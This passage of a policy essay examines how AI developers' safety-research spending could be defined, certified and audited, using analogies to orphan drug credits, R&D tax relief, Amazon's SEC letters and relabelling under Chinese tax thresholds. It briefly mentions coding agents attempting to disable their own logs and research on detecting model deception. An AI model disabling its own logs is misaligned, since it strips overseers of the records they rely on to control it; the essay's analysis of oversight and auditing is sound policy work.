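Arbel's model is the tax credit in the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewards companies for developing drugs for rare diseases. A company applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, to have its drug designated for a particular disease, so the tax authority does not have to decide which diseases are rare. The disease must affect fewer than 200,000 people in the United States, or the company must have no reasonable prospect of recovering its costs from US sales. The company also has to explain why the drug might work.

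The credit then covers clinical testing for that disease between designation and approval. Congress set it at 50% of the cost and reduced it to 25% starting in 2018. Tests done before designation generally don't count, so a company can't wait until it files its taxes to classify its research as rare-disease work.

The FDA also has a rule to stop companies from making a common disease look rare by dividing its patients into small groups. A company may use a smaller group only if some property of the drug makes it unsuitable for everyone else with the disease. Similarly, if a company presented one piece of a commercial training run as a separate safety project, a safety certifier could ask whether there was any technical reason to separate it.

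Arbel credits the law with hundreds of approved drugs and says it solved an allocation problem, since drug companies already had money. The comparison with AI is good on that point but weaker on how officials decide what qualifies. The FDA can check how many people have a disease, and the company can't change that number, but no similar number determines whether AI research counts as safety. The drug credit also has a clear end date, when the drug is approved, while a developer may keep changing a safety method for as long as it uses it. Narotzki notes that the draft acknowledges that safety work lacks such clear regulatory endpoints.

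The narrowness of the FDA's orphan drug designation is worth copying. The FDA designates one drug for one disease, and a company that tests the same drug for a common illness gets no orphan credit for those tests. A designation for "alignment" would be too broad, as one for "medicine" would be. An AI designation could instead name a method and a danger, such as "monitoring coding agents for attempts to disable their own logs".

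### One agency for the science and another for the money

Someone with technical knowledge would have to issue these designations. ARI's memo leaves the decision with the Treasury and the IRS, and Narotzki notes that tax authorities may lack the expertise to evaluate claims about AI.

Several countries solve this by dividing the work. In Norway, the Research Council decides whether a project qualifies, and the tax administration settles the credit after an auditor has confirmed the costs. Germany has a certification office for research projects. Its decision that a project is R&D binds the local tax office, which then works out how much the company gets. Australia also has two agencies, but registering an activity there does not mean anyone has approved it, and Moreton spent years defending its work on the gas plant after registering it.

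A technical agency would decide whether an AI developer's project on detecting deception was safety research, and the tax agency would check the salaries and computing bills. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, might be able to do the technical part, and it would have few clients. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a later plan for federal regulation from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would apply only to companies that train models with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training. ARI expects a handful of developers to meet both thresholds, although each might have hundreds of projects.

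The division is less clear for AI than for most industries, because assessing the largest costs requires technical knowledge. A tax inspector can confirm that a company used five million chip-hours, but deciding whether a certified safety project needed all of them takes someone who understands the experiment. The technical agency would therefore have to approve a computing budget along with the subject.

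A certifier would matter even more if safety research became compulsory. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a research group, to set a minimum share of computing for "transparent safety research". A company below the minimum could comply by moving chips to safety research or by persuading someone that its existing work counted. The paper itself defines safety research as building knowledge that reduces later hazard. This definition is sensible for an economic model, but no certifier can observe how much hazard a project will prevent.

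### Rulings before the money is spent

In some countries, a company can ask whether its activities qualify before it makes a claim. In Australia, a favourable advance finding binds the tax office and can cover three income years, provided that the company does what it described. This kind of approval is compulsory for research abroad, and T.D.S. Biz lost its claim for the electric tricycle because it had none.

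In the UK, HMRC decides claims for R&D tax relief itself, without a separate science agency. It takes account of evidence from the company's competent professional, a practitioner skilled in the relevant field. Since 2015 it has offered small companies making their first claim advance assurance that covers their first three accounting periods. In 2025 the government consulted on wider use of such clearances. In its November Budget it announced a pilot for spring 2026 that would let small and medium-sized companies settle key points of a claim beforehand, though neither scheme is for companies the size of Google.

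An advance ruling would help prevent companies from inventing a safety purpose after the fact. The developer would have to describe the danger, the method and the computing it expected to use before it knew how the project would turn out, and the certifier could later compare that description with the job logs. Publishing the rulings, with secrets removed, would also gradually make a vague list more exact. After twenty decisions on human-AI collaboration, companies would have a fair idea of whether a new layout for a coding assistant counted as safety work.

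The main difficulty is that certification is slow compared with AI research. A drug company can wait months for a designation because its trials take years, but an AI team may think of an experiment and finish it within a week. Requiring a ruling for each experiment would mostly delay safety research. It would make more sense for the outside body to certify a research programme for a year, let the developer assign experiments to it, and rule separately only on the largest training runs.

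### Auditors under the White House accord and Illinois law

AI developers will soon have outside auditors for other reasons. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The six companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They are also to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

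None of these commitments mentions spending. An auditor who tests whether a company's safety controls work has no particular reason to find out what they cost, and a company could have excellent controls and a false spending figure. The auditors could check spending if the companies asked them to, because they will presumably already see some of the systems and records they would need. The companies would have to give them a definition of safety spending, access to computing logs and budgets, and permission to publish the result. Because the companies hire the auditors, they could also decline to do any of this.

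Illinois offers a firmer basis because it will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law resembles California's, which makes developers publish safety frameworks. If a developer promised resources in its framework, such as 10% of research computing for a list of named projects, an auditor checking whether it had followed the framework would have a reason to check that promise too. The audit might not cover a promise made only in a blog post.

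A developer could still pass such an audit with a misleading number. ARI's later plan distinguishes compliance (whether a developer follows its own framework) from adequacy (whether the framework is good enough). A developer that defined safety research as "all work on model quality" could pass a compliance audit with a safety share of 90%. ARI would let private auditors help with compliance but reserve adequacy for the government. Once enough qualified auditors exist, the government would also assign one of the two auditors who examine a developer in each area of risk, so that the developer could not choose both. For spending claims, the government would need to define safety research before the auditors began counting.

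## The case that no reliable line can be drawn

An auditor needs a definition to check a safety figure against, and a sceptic may doubt that any definition could reliably separate safety work from other work. Amazon made this argument about ordinary R&D in 2017 and 2018, when the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked it to report its research costs separately. Amazon declined, and the SEC dropped the matter.

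### Two lists in the US accounting standard

The SEC based its request on ASC 730, the US accounting standard for R&D. Its core dates from 1974, when the Financial Accounting Standards Board issued it as FAS 2. The standard defines research as a planned search for new knowledge that could lead to a new or significantly better product or process, and development as turning such knowledge into a plan or design. Justin Fox's *Amazon Doesn't Believe in Research and Development Spending* (Bloomberg View, 2018) explains that routine changes to existing products don't count, even if they are improvements.

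Two lists of examples help companies apply the definition. These are some of the main entries:

| Typically R&D | Typically not R&D |
|---|---|
| Laboratory research aimed at new knowledge | Quality control and routine testing during commercial production |
| Designing and testing possible products or processes | Trouble-shooting when commercial production breaks down |
| Building and testing prototypes before production | Routine efforts to refine, enrich or otherwise improve an existing product |
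| Engineering a product until it is ready to manufacture | Adapting an existing product to a customer's needs |

The lists suit a factory better than a software company. A pump has a design stage and then a production stage, but programmers can keep changing a program for as long as customers use it. The OECD makes a similar point in its draft guidance on software. A crash can destroy a prototype aircraft, but faulty code survives. Developers can repair and retest it many times, which makes it hard to say when the experiment ended and the product began.

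Companies generally deduct spending on both R&D and routine product improvements from profit immediately, so how they classify the work affects the R&D total they have to disclose but seldom changes their profit. Amazon had little at stake in the dispute except the research figure.

### Amazon's letters to the SEC

Starting with its 1999 annual report, Amazon combined R&D with other costs under the heading "technology and content". The total reached $22.6 billion in 2017 and included data centre costs and the pay of people who chose and displayed products on the website. Most people who rank companies by research spending counted the whole total as R&D, which put Amazon first in the world by several billion dollars.

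In September 2017 the SEC asked Amazon for its total R&D cost and a breakdown by project or activity, sorted if possible by the two lists. Amazon replied in October that it researched, designed, developed and maintained its products all at once. The teams behind Alexa, its voice assistant, built new skills while maintaining the old ones, and these activities were "not easily distinguishable operationally". The SEC repeated its request in November.

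In its second reply, in December 2017, Amazon said that it did not manage its business by separating research from other improvements and that its employees routinely worked on both. Work on a new product, it said, often improved an existing one. Amazon thought the drafters of FAS 2 had assumed planned, focused projects with specific objectives, which was not how Amazon operated. It also feared that reporting a figure for R&D alone would make it look less innovative than it was.

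In January 2018, the SEC asked more pointedly whether Amazon's R&D costs were material, meaning they would matter to investors, and whether the company could at least estimate them. If it couldn't, the SEC thought Amazon should tell investors so and explain why.

In February 2018 Amazon answered that any dividing line "would be imprecise and inconsistent with our approach to innovation". It said that dividing the costs would take such subjective judgement that the result would mislead investors. Amazon also considered the figure immaterial, partly because analysts had asked about R&D only once in three years of earnings calls. It declined to explain the missing figure in its accounts because, it said, companies don't normally explain why they leave out immaterial information.

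The argument about materiality is weak. Even a quarter of $22.6 billion would have been nearly twice Amazon's 2017 profit, and analysts may not have asked because they were already using the larger total. Amazon also undermined its claim that the two kinds of work were inseparable when it told the SEC that formulating, testing and designing Alexa had cost less than refining and improving it since. That comparison requires at least a rough idea of both amounts.

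The argument about how Amazon's employees worked is much better. If an engineer spends a morning fixing a fault in Alexa and finds a new way to recognise speech in the process, no timesheet will correctly divide the morning between repair and research.

Thompson (2018), the SEC accountant who had begun the correspondence, closed the review on 9 March without another request. His two-sentence letter did not accept Amazon's reasoning and reminded the company that it remained responsible for its disclosures, whatever SEC staff did or didn't do.

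Amazon described its technology costs as "principally" research and development in its 2016 accounts, but dropped that description from the revised wording it offered the SEC in October 2017. Investors may therefore have ended up with less information than before.

Amazon's heading is now "technology and infrastructure". The total under it was $108.5 billion in 2025, up 23% from the year before, mainly because of spending on infrastructure. It still combines researchers' pay with the cost of running the online stores and the data centres that Amazon rents to other companies, so using it as a measure of R&D would count those data centres' electricity bills as research. When defending the tax deduction for R&D, Huseman (2025), Amazon's vice president for public policy, told Senator Elizabeth Warren that the company spends "tens of billions of dollars each year" on R&D.

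### The same argument about AI safety

A developer could apply most of Amazon's argument to safety work. Its engineers may improve a model's honesty and its usefulness in the same week, and its managers may plan and budget for the model as a whole. Safety work and other development also use some of the same methods.

Preference training can make a model more capable as well as better behaved, because people tend to prefer competent answers. Oversight research looks for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot fully judge. One method is to check each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. These checks can expose a model that is misleading its users, but a developer can also use them to train the model to do better mathematics. An interpretability researcher who finds out why a model invents facts may have found both a warning sign of deception and a way to make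 the product more accurate.

Fox had some sympathy for Amazon, because treating research as separate from everyday work might have harmed the company's culture. The same worry is more serious for safety. If a developer reports safety as a separate category, engineers whose work falls outside it may decide that safety is somebody else's job.

### Do safety tests measure capability?

Ren and colleagues studied the overlap in *Safetywashing*. They gave 26 chat models twelve ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and used a statistical method called principal component analysis to combine the results into one capability score. The method finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. Here it captured about 71% of the variation among the models:

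*Capability score = sum of (standardised test score × weight of that test)*

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. They counted any correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

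In this selection of their results, a higher test score always means a safer model.

| Safety test | What a good score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, used in oversight research | Understanding long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
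| Calibration error | Being as confident as accuracy warrants | 20.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety tests largely tracked capability. The computing used to train a model had a 79.8% correlation with its MT-Bench ranking, about as high as the capability score's. A developer could therefore have raised its score on MT-Bench, a supposed measure of alignment, by paying for a larger training run.

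The most useful finding for a sceptic is that plausible arguments did not reliably predict which tests would track capability. Among tests of resistance to attacks, the correlation with capability was 81.5% for ANLI, a set of questions chosen to fool older language models, but negative for all three kinds of jailbreak. An official who picks out safety research by how project descriptions sound would be relying on the same kind of argument. A project's origin is no better a guide, and Ren and colleagues complain that people often accept research as safety work because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it.

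They did not conclude that the line is impossible to draw, however. They propose defining safety research by goals that experiments can separate from general capability, and some of their results show how to do it. Calibration is a good example. A common measure of it, the Brier score, is the sum of two parts:

*Brier score = calibration error² + refinement term*

The Brier score combines calibration error, which is the typical gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, with a refinement term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%. Both have a calibration error of zero, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24. Lower is better, so the more accurate model appears to be better calibrated. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5%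 correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for calibration error alone. Much of the apparent overlap between calibration and capability therefore came from the choice of measure.

The negative correlations are also evidence that safety and general capability do not always improve together. More capable models knew more that could help someone make a biological weapon, so a developer could not improve its safety score on this measure by making its models more capable in general. It could improve the score by making a model worse at everything, though, so an assessor would also need to see the capability results.

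These results are limited as evidence about spending because Ren and colleagues compared finished models, not research projects. Scores on a test can rise with capability across 26 models even if a particular project raises the score without making any model more capable. A better experiment would apply a new method to one model and measure safety and capability before and after. Even that experiment could not classify failed safety projects, which also cost money. The study also left out interpretability, which had no well-established benchmarks.

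The percentages are now mainly of historical interest. The 26 models sampled ranged from half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to more than a hundred times that, and such a wide range tends to produce strong correlations. Today's leading models are far more capable than any in the sample, and Ren and colleagues advised repeating the measurements as training methods change.

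Work published in 2026 has not settled where the boundary of safety research lies. Westover and Sheffield thought it too fuzzy to classify work accurately, while Dean and Larsen had more confidence in auditors. Anthropic's published share shows that a company can identify some work as safety research, but not that another company would classify the same projects the same way.

### Lines that Amazon already draws

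Amazon separates research from other work when it claims tax credits. Its accounts show research tax credits of $2.2 billion for 2023, $2.6 billion for 2024 and $2.4 billion for 2025. To claim them, it had to calculate its qualifying costs and be ready to defend the figure to the IRS. The OECD cites Amazon's refusal to report research spending separately as an example of the difficulties facing statisticians, but also points out that the company's accounts mention these credits.

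In the October 2017 letter, Amazon also told the SEC that it had treated $511 million of spending on internal software and website development as an asset in 2016, including $94 million of stock-based pay. US rules allow a company to do this for the cost of building such software but not for the cost of maintaining it. Amazon had therefore separated development from maintenance for part of its spending, even though it said in the same letter that similar activities were hard to distinguish. It also divided its infrastructure costs among its businesses according to how much each one used.

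Amazon could fairly reply that these are different lines. The tax credit covers only certain costs of certain research, and a cautious company can leave out any project it isn't sure about. The credits therefore show that Amazon can calculate a defensible minimum, which is easier than calculating the true total. Even the minimum may stay provisional for a long time. In early 2026 the IRS was still examining Amazon's tax returns for 2016 onwards, although the examination covers much more than research.

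A defensible minimum figure for R&D would still be useful to investors, as would one for safety spending. The OECD worries that if companies stop distinguishing R&D from other technology spending, some may not answer research surveys and others may report all their technology spending as R&D.

### A default for work that nobody can assign

Accountants don't need a perfect line between research and development if they have a rule for the cases they cannot decide. Under IAS 38, the international standard, a company that cannot separate the research phase of a project from the development phase must treat all the spending as research. The standard never treats research spending as an asset, and it treats development spending as one only if the company can show that the project is feasible and likely to earn money, and that the company intends to finish it, has the resources to do so, can use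 or sell the result, and can measure the cost reliably.

Suppose a company spends €10 million on a new program, €6 million of it after the project has met all the conditions. With good records, it charges €4 million against this year's profit and reports a €6 million asset. If it cannot tell the phases apart, it charges the full €10 million, and it cannot later record the €6 million as an asset even if it finds a better argument for doing so.

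This default gives a company that wants to report a higher profit a reason to keep good records. It works less well on a company that wants to report a lower profit, perhaps to make next year look better, because that company can get the result it wants by keeping poor records.

By default, unassigned work should not count as safety spending. Developers want a high safety share whether or not capability research is capped, so this default would restrain them. Anthropic's exclusion of mixed work had much the same effect. ASC 730 has no such default for deciding between its two lists, which helped Amazon answer the SEC's questions by describing its culture instead of giving a number.

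Publishing the unassigned amount alongside a narrow figure would be a simple remedy for Amazon's complaint that such a figure understates the total. Readers would then have a minimum and a maximum for the safety share. If the unassigned part was large, they could ask why, and whether apportionment could reduce it.

### What remains of the objection

When the same training examples make a model both safer and easier to sell, neither a default rule nor better records can show how much of their cost was for safety. A rule can only ensure that the cost is assigned consistently.

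This makes comparisons between companies unreliable, because the figures reflect how each company organises its work as well as how much it does for safety. Suppose one developer uses 8% of its research computing to study deception in small experimental models, and another uses 8% to make its main model more honest, with examples that also improve the product. Under the default, the first reports a safety share of 8% and the second reports zero, with 8% unassigned, even though the second may well have done more to protect its customers.

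Two careful assessors might also disagree. A developer could test this by giving two independent teams the same 200 project descriptions and computing logs. If one team put the safety share at 5% and the other at 9%, a rise from 6% to 7% the following year would be almost meaningless to readers.

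## Whether rewarding a label makes companies misapply it

Honest assessors can disagree about where safety research ends. A company that gains from reporting more of it has a reason to count every doubtful case, and perhaps to count work that clearly does not qualify. Tax relief for research is a good place to check how often companies do this, because governments have granted it for decades and tax officials can demand the records behind a claim.

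### Error and fraud in UK research relief

HMRC first estimated that it lost 3.6% of the research relief it paid out for the 2020–21 tax year, or £336 million, to error and fraud. Detailed checks of randomly selected claims by small and medium-sized companies then led it to raise its estimate for the same year to 16.7%, or £1.13 billion, according to the accountants' body ICAEW.

Until April 2024, the UK had a generous scheme for small companies and an expenditure credit used mainly by large ones. It then replaced them with a merged credit open to all companies and a smaller scheme for loss-making companies that do a lot of research. The table groups each old scheme with its closest successor. The first two rows come from HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024) and the others from the accounts HMRC published in July 2026.

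| Year | Small-company scheme | Expenditure credit | All research relief | Amount lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 24.4% | 3.6% | 16.7% | £1,127m |
| 2021–22 | 25.8% | 4.6% | 17.6% | £1,337m |
| 2022–23 | 14.7% | 3.3% | 9.9% | £759m |
| 2023–24 | 11.1% | 3.2% | 6.4% | £493m |
| 2024–25 (projected) | 11.0% | 3.1% | 5.3% | £442m |
| 2025–26 (projected) | 11.0% | 4.4% | 5.3% | £475m |

For the 2023–24 estimate, HMRC drew 350 small-company claims at random, with extra weight on large claims. Caseworkers finished 334 of the enquiries in time and found spending that did not qualify in 109, about a third. HMRC then added an allowance for errors the caseworkers had missed. For large companies, experienced caseworkers did desk reviews of 106 claims. HMRC had previously estimated the large-company rate from other tax data, and these reviews raised it from 0.8% to 1.3%.

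Because the samples are small, the true rate for the small-company scheme in 2023–24 could plausibly be from 7.4% to 15.5%, and HMRC says the fall from 14.7% the year before may be chance. The last two rows are projections, and HMRC will probably not report random checks of 2025–26 returns until its 2028–29 accounts. The expenditure credit's projected rate rises to 4.4% because small companies are moving into the merged scheme. HMRC assumes that 11% of their relief is wrong, compared with 1.3% for large companies.

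### What was wrong with the claims

HMRC's most detailed figures cover small-company claims from 2021–22. About 49% of these claims were fully correct, 21% included some qualifying research but overstated the relief due, and 30% involved no qualifying research. Caseworkers found signs of fraud in fewer than 10% of the claims they examined. HMRC attributes most of the other incorrect claims to mistakes and lack of care, so the error rate doesn't measure deliberate relabelling.

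HMRC illustrates the problem with a made-up restaurant. A tax agent who knows little about the business persuades the owner that developing recipes is research. The restaurant receives £4,000, the agent keeps £1,600 of it, and a year later HMRC asks for the £4,000 back with interest. Real cases like this appear to have been common. In hotels and catering, 91% of the money was claimed wrongly, compared with 15% in manufacturing. The share was 64% for first-time claimants and 21% for experienced ones.

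Leading AI developers are less like that restaurant than like the companies that claimed for over £1 million of spending. Of those companies' claims, 75% were fully correct, 6% included no research and 19% included some research but overstated it. By analogy, a developer that overstates its safety figure is more likely to add other work to real safety research than to invent the whole figure. This is harder for outsiders to spot because the company can point to real researchers and published papers. The sums can also be large even when the error rate is low. HMRC estimated that these biggest claims were wrong by £290 million, more than a fifth of the total error for small and medium-sized companies.

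### What changed after the reforms

Since August 2023, companies have had to claim online, describe their projects on a standard form, and name a responsible officer and any adviser who helped. Previously, about half of claimants sent no supporting information. The government also stopped most agents from receiving their clients' payments, because more than 90% of the claims showing signs of fraud had used that arrangement. HMRC now has over 500 people checking research claims, up from about 100 in 2020–21.

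The number of small-company claims fell by 23% between 2021–22 and 2022–23. The value of claims fell most where spending was below £20,000, and in industries such as hospitality and the arts, where HMRC expects little research. This pattern is consistent with the changes mainly deterring bad claimants. The error rate in the small-company scheme has also more than halved since 2021–22, which is probably not due to chance. HMRC attributes the fall partly to the new form, but so many things changed in a short time that nobody can say how much each measure contributed. According to HMRC's *Research and Development (R&D) Communication Forum Minutes*, there were no major changes to the law in 2025.

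The extra checking had drawbacks. The day after HMRC published the first results of its random checks, the Chartered Institute of Taxation's *Action on R&D error and fraud vital* (2023) urged HMRC not to tackle errors at the expense of genuine claims. In 2023–24, checks took 246 days on average, and 23% ended without any correction. HMRC upheld 207 of the 475 complaints it decided that year.

The official who audits HMRC's accounts has objected to the level of error every year since 2019–20. He is now considering raising the 1% threshold, because getting error below that level might cost more than it saves. A safety standard would also need to set a tolerance for error. If a company published a safety share of 6% and 11% of that was wrongly included, the true share would be about 5.3%. Most readers would care little about the difference, but it would matter a great deal to a company with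 a legal minimum of 6%, because the company would have missed it.

### Bunching at China's research thresholds

UK officials had to examine claims one by one to find the errors, whereas economists found relabelling in China from patterns in companies' tax returns.

China's InnoCom programme cut corporate income tax from 25% to 15% for certified high-tech companies. After a 2008 reform, a small company had to spend at least 6% of its sales on research to qualify, a medium-sized company 4% and a large company 3%. Suppose a large company had sales of 300 million yuan, a taxable profit of 30 million and research spending of 8 million, which was 1 million less than it needed to qualify. Recording 1 million yuan of office costs as research would save it 3 million in tax.

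In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) analysed tax records for about 300,000 manufacturers a year, roughly 8% of which reported any research. They counted how many companies reported each level of research spending. In 2011, small companies bunched at 6%, medium-sized ones at 4% and large ones at 3%, and no group bunched at another group's threshold. Large foreign companies had their own low tax rates until 2008 and began to bunch only after losing them.

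The economists then estimated what companies would have reported without the programme. They fitted a smooth curve to the companies too far from a threshold to be affected by it, and used the curve to fill in the range around the threshold. Within that range, large companies reported about 25% more research in 2011 than this estimate, medium-sized ones 17% more and small ones 10% more.

They used a Chinese accounting rule to find out how much of this increase was real. Companies in China record research under administrative expenses, along with office equipment, business travel, administrators' salaries and similar items. A company that really does more research has no particular reason to spend less on travel, but one that relabels travel as research will report lower administrative expenses outside research. These other expenses dropped sharply at each threshold. For large companies, they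 fell by 0.8% of sales, more than a quarter of the research spending needed to qualify.

The drop in other expenses shows that companies probably relabelled, but it does not measure how much, because the companies that chose to qualify differed from those that did not. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which each company decides whether to aim for the lower tax rate and whether to reach it through research or relabelling. They adjusted the model until it reproduced the bunching, the drop in other expenses and the differences in productivity among large companies. In the fitted model, relabelling accounts for 24.2% of reported research on average, ranging from 4.3% for a company near the low end to 42.3% for one near the high end.

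The 24.2% is a share of all the research these companies reported. Relabelling probably made up a much larger share of the increase. In the model, the median company that qualified raised its real research by 16.4%. If such a company reported 100 yuan of research, about 76 would be real, and about 65 of that would have been spent without the programme. The programme would then have added about 11 yuan of real research and 24 yuan of relabelled spending. This calculation is rough because it combines an average with a median.

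Some of the apparent relabelling may have been innocent, since a company with a tax cut at stake might go through its accounts more carefully and find research it had previously recorded as something else. The economists repeated their estimates assuming that a quarter of the drop in other expenses was genuine, and the main results barely changed. One of them, Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato, described companies as "gaming the system a little bit" in The Duke Chronicle's *Chinese companies leverage 'research and development' for tax cuts, study finds* (2018).

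### Rewards also produce real research

The same study found that the Chinese companies also did more research, so the reward did not only lead them to misapply the label. Among those that qualified, even companies at the tenth percentile of responsiveness increased their research by about 10%.

A 2016 UK study by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and co-authors provides stronger evidence. It compared companies just below and just above the size limit for claiming more generous tax relief. These companies should be much alike apart from the relief, so a later difference in what they do is probably due to the tax rules. The companies below the limit did more research and obtained more patents. A company can't get a patent by relabelling other spending as research, which suggests that the increase in research was at least partly real.

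In the United States, the Congressional Research Service estimates that the research credit lowers the cost of research by 8.6%. Older studies suggest that research grows by about 1% for each 1% fall in its cost, and recent ones suggest 2% to 4%. At those rates, the credit would raise research spending by 8.6% to 34.3%. Such estimates may be too high where they rely on what companies report, because existing costs relabelled as research look the same as new research spending.

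A government might reasonably accept some relabelling if the incentive also leads to more research. Chen and colleagues calculated that the Chinese programme would be worth its cost if the research had modest benefits for other companies. But even when an incentive works well as policy, relabelling can make the reported figure an unreliable measure of how much research a company does.

### Exaggeration without a tax benefit

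Developers get no tax relief for most claims about safety spending, so the closest comparison may be the research spending that companies report to investors.

US companies have different incentives to label costs as research on their tax returns and in their published accounts. On a tax return, the label can earn a credit. Laplante, Skaife and colleagues (2019), in *Limits of tax regulation*, found that companies exploited ambiguous rules to count indirect costs as research for the credit. In published accounts, relabelling ordinary running costs as research seldom changes a company's profit. Shen (2013) argued that managers still have a reason to do it, because investors see research as an investment and value it more highly than other spending.

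A change in Chinese accounting rules came close to testing whether companies misapply a label when they are rewarded for using it. In 2018, listed companies had to start reporting their research expense on its own line in the income statement, where more people would see it, instead of in the notes to their accounts. *Does Financial Information Presentation Format Matter?* (Mohanram, Sun and colleagues, 2022) compared the three years before the change with the three years after it. Reported research spending rose, but companies got less innovation for each yuan they said they spent. The increase was concentrated in private companies. State-owned companies, whose managers generally aren't evaluated on the share price, do not seem to have raised their figures.

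The study's best evidence comes from companies' 2018 accounts, which repeated the 2017 figure for research spending so that readers could compare the two years. The 2017 work was over, so the figure should have stayed the same. Companies facing more pressure from competitors revised it upwards by more, which suggests that they later reclassified general administrative costs as research.

Investors were only partly misled. After the change, a given amount of reported research added less to a company's market value than before. Discounting the figures was sensible, but it was unfair to honest companies, whose figures were presumably discounted too.

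Relabelling can do less harm than other responses to an incentive. Oswald, Ryu and Zarowin (2023), in *R&D Accounting, Earnings Management, and Investment Efficiency*, studied UK companies that moved to international accounting rules and had to start treating some development spending as an asset. Before the switch, these companies cut research to meet profit targets. Afterwards they lowered the expense they reported instead, which made their accounts less reliable but left research budgets intact.

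### A fixed quota for safety

No government appears to have required any AI developer to spend a fixed share of its resources on safety, so this argument is by analogy. A legal minimum, such as the one the AI Futures Project has proposed for safety research, would work much like the Chinese thresholds. A company just short of the minimum would gain a lot from a small reclassification, while a company well above it would gain nothing by reclassifying more.

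Suppose a developer must use at least 10% of its research computing for safety, and it currently uses 80 of its 1,000 units. It could comply by moving 20 units from capability work to safety research, which would slow its next model. It could avoid that delay by relabeling 20 units of ordinary product testing as safety research. It could also reclassify 200 units of other research as product operations, which would cut the total to 800 units and raise the safety share to 10%.

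Chinese companies could also have met their thresholds by underreporting sales, because the thresholds were a percentage of sales. Chen and colleagues found no sign that they did. Their customers' and suppliers' invoices gave the tax authority a separate record of sales, and managers did not want to report low sales because their superiors judged them on the figure. An AI developer has no such restraint on how it divides its computing. A cloud provider may know how many chips a developer rents, but not necessarily what each job is for.

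An auditor could borrow the economists' method by looking for a drop in a neighbouring category. If safety research rises by three percentage points in the quarter when the minimum takes effect, and general testing falls by three, the auditor should ask to see the jobs that moved. This would require developers to report all their categories together. The bunching itself would not help, because half a dozen developers are too few to show a pattern.

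Despite these problems, a threshold does better than an ordinary credit in the model of Chen and colleagues when relabelling is common, because inspectors can concentrate on the few companies that apply. The advantage would be small for frontier AI, where an auditor could examine every developer under either system. The size of the reward matters more. In their simulations with a 6% threshold, cutting the favoured tax rate from 21% to 10% raised the relabelled share by almost ten percentage points. A safety quota with very heavy penalties would probably need much better auditing than one with light penalties.

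### A rule that rewards growth

A government may prefer to reward only increases in research spending, so that it doesn't pay for research that would have happened anyway. The US research credit has tried to do this, but the Congressional Research Service concludes that it failed. The credit now targets additional research no better than a flat credit would.

One version of the credit pays 14% of qualifying costs above half of the company's average for the previous three years. An extra $100 of research earns $14 this year. It also raises the three-year average by $33 in each of the next three years, which cuts the credit by about $2.33 each year, or $7 in total. Because those cuts come later, the credit is really worth about 8% of the extra spending. The other version pays 20% of spending above a base, but the base can't be less than half of the current year's spending. Nearly all companies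 are at that limit, so their real rate is 10%.

An all-or-nothing growth rule, like the one in ARI's proposed safety credit, would also reward uneven spending, which could make safety researchers' jobs less stable. A developer that spent $40 million on safety every year would never qualify. If it alternated between $30 million and $50 million, it would spend the same amount over four years but collect a 25% credit on $50 million twice, for a total of $25 million.

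Relabelling is harder to sustain under a growth rule than under a quota, because each exaggeration becomes part of the next year's baseline. If a developer's real safety spending stayed at $40 million and it had to show growth of 5% a year, it would need to report $51 million by the fifth year, $11 million of it relabelled. An auditor who compared the fifth year with the first would have a good chance of noticing, but one who compared only consecutive years might miss it.

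### A voluntary published share

A developer that publishes its safety share voluntarily has less to gain from a small exaggeration, because no reward depends on reaching a particular number. The Chinese accounting change suggests that concern for reputation can still affect the figures companies report, especially once competitors publish theirs. The comparison is loose, though. Those companies were appealing to investors, who like research because they expect it to make money, and investors may not expect that of AI safety work.

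Voluntary figures can mislead even if everyone who publishes is honest. Suppose five developers have true safety shares of 2%, 3%, 4%, 6% and 10%, and only the last two think their figures are good enough to announce. The published average would be 8%, while the true average is 5%. A voluntary promise, such as OpenAI's 20% pledge, also gives a company a reason to reinterpret the promise if it falls behind.

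A confidential statistical survey would remove most of the temptation to exaggerate, but officials would check the answers much less than they check tax claims. Even HMRC, which can demand records, underestimated the error rate in R&D tax claims more than fourfold until it examined claims at random. Some companies might also copy an exaggerated figure from their tax return. A statistical agency could reduce these problems by checking a few answers against computing logs each year. It could then publish a fairly reliable total for the industry, but the public would not know how much each developer contributed.

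## What records and expert testimony have persuaded courts

A company has less to gain from mislabeling work if an outsider can catch it. Amazon's argument implies that outsiders would have little chance of doing so, because the company itself cannot tell which work was research. Tax cases are more encouraging, because judges who are not engineers have often had to decide whether engineers were doing research, and similar kinds of evidence have persuaded them each time.

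### What US companies must file

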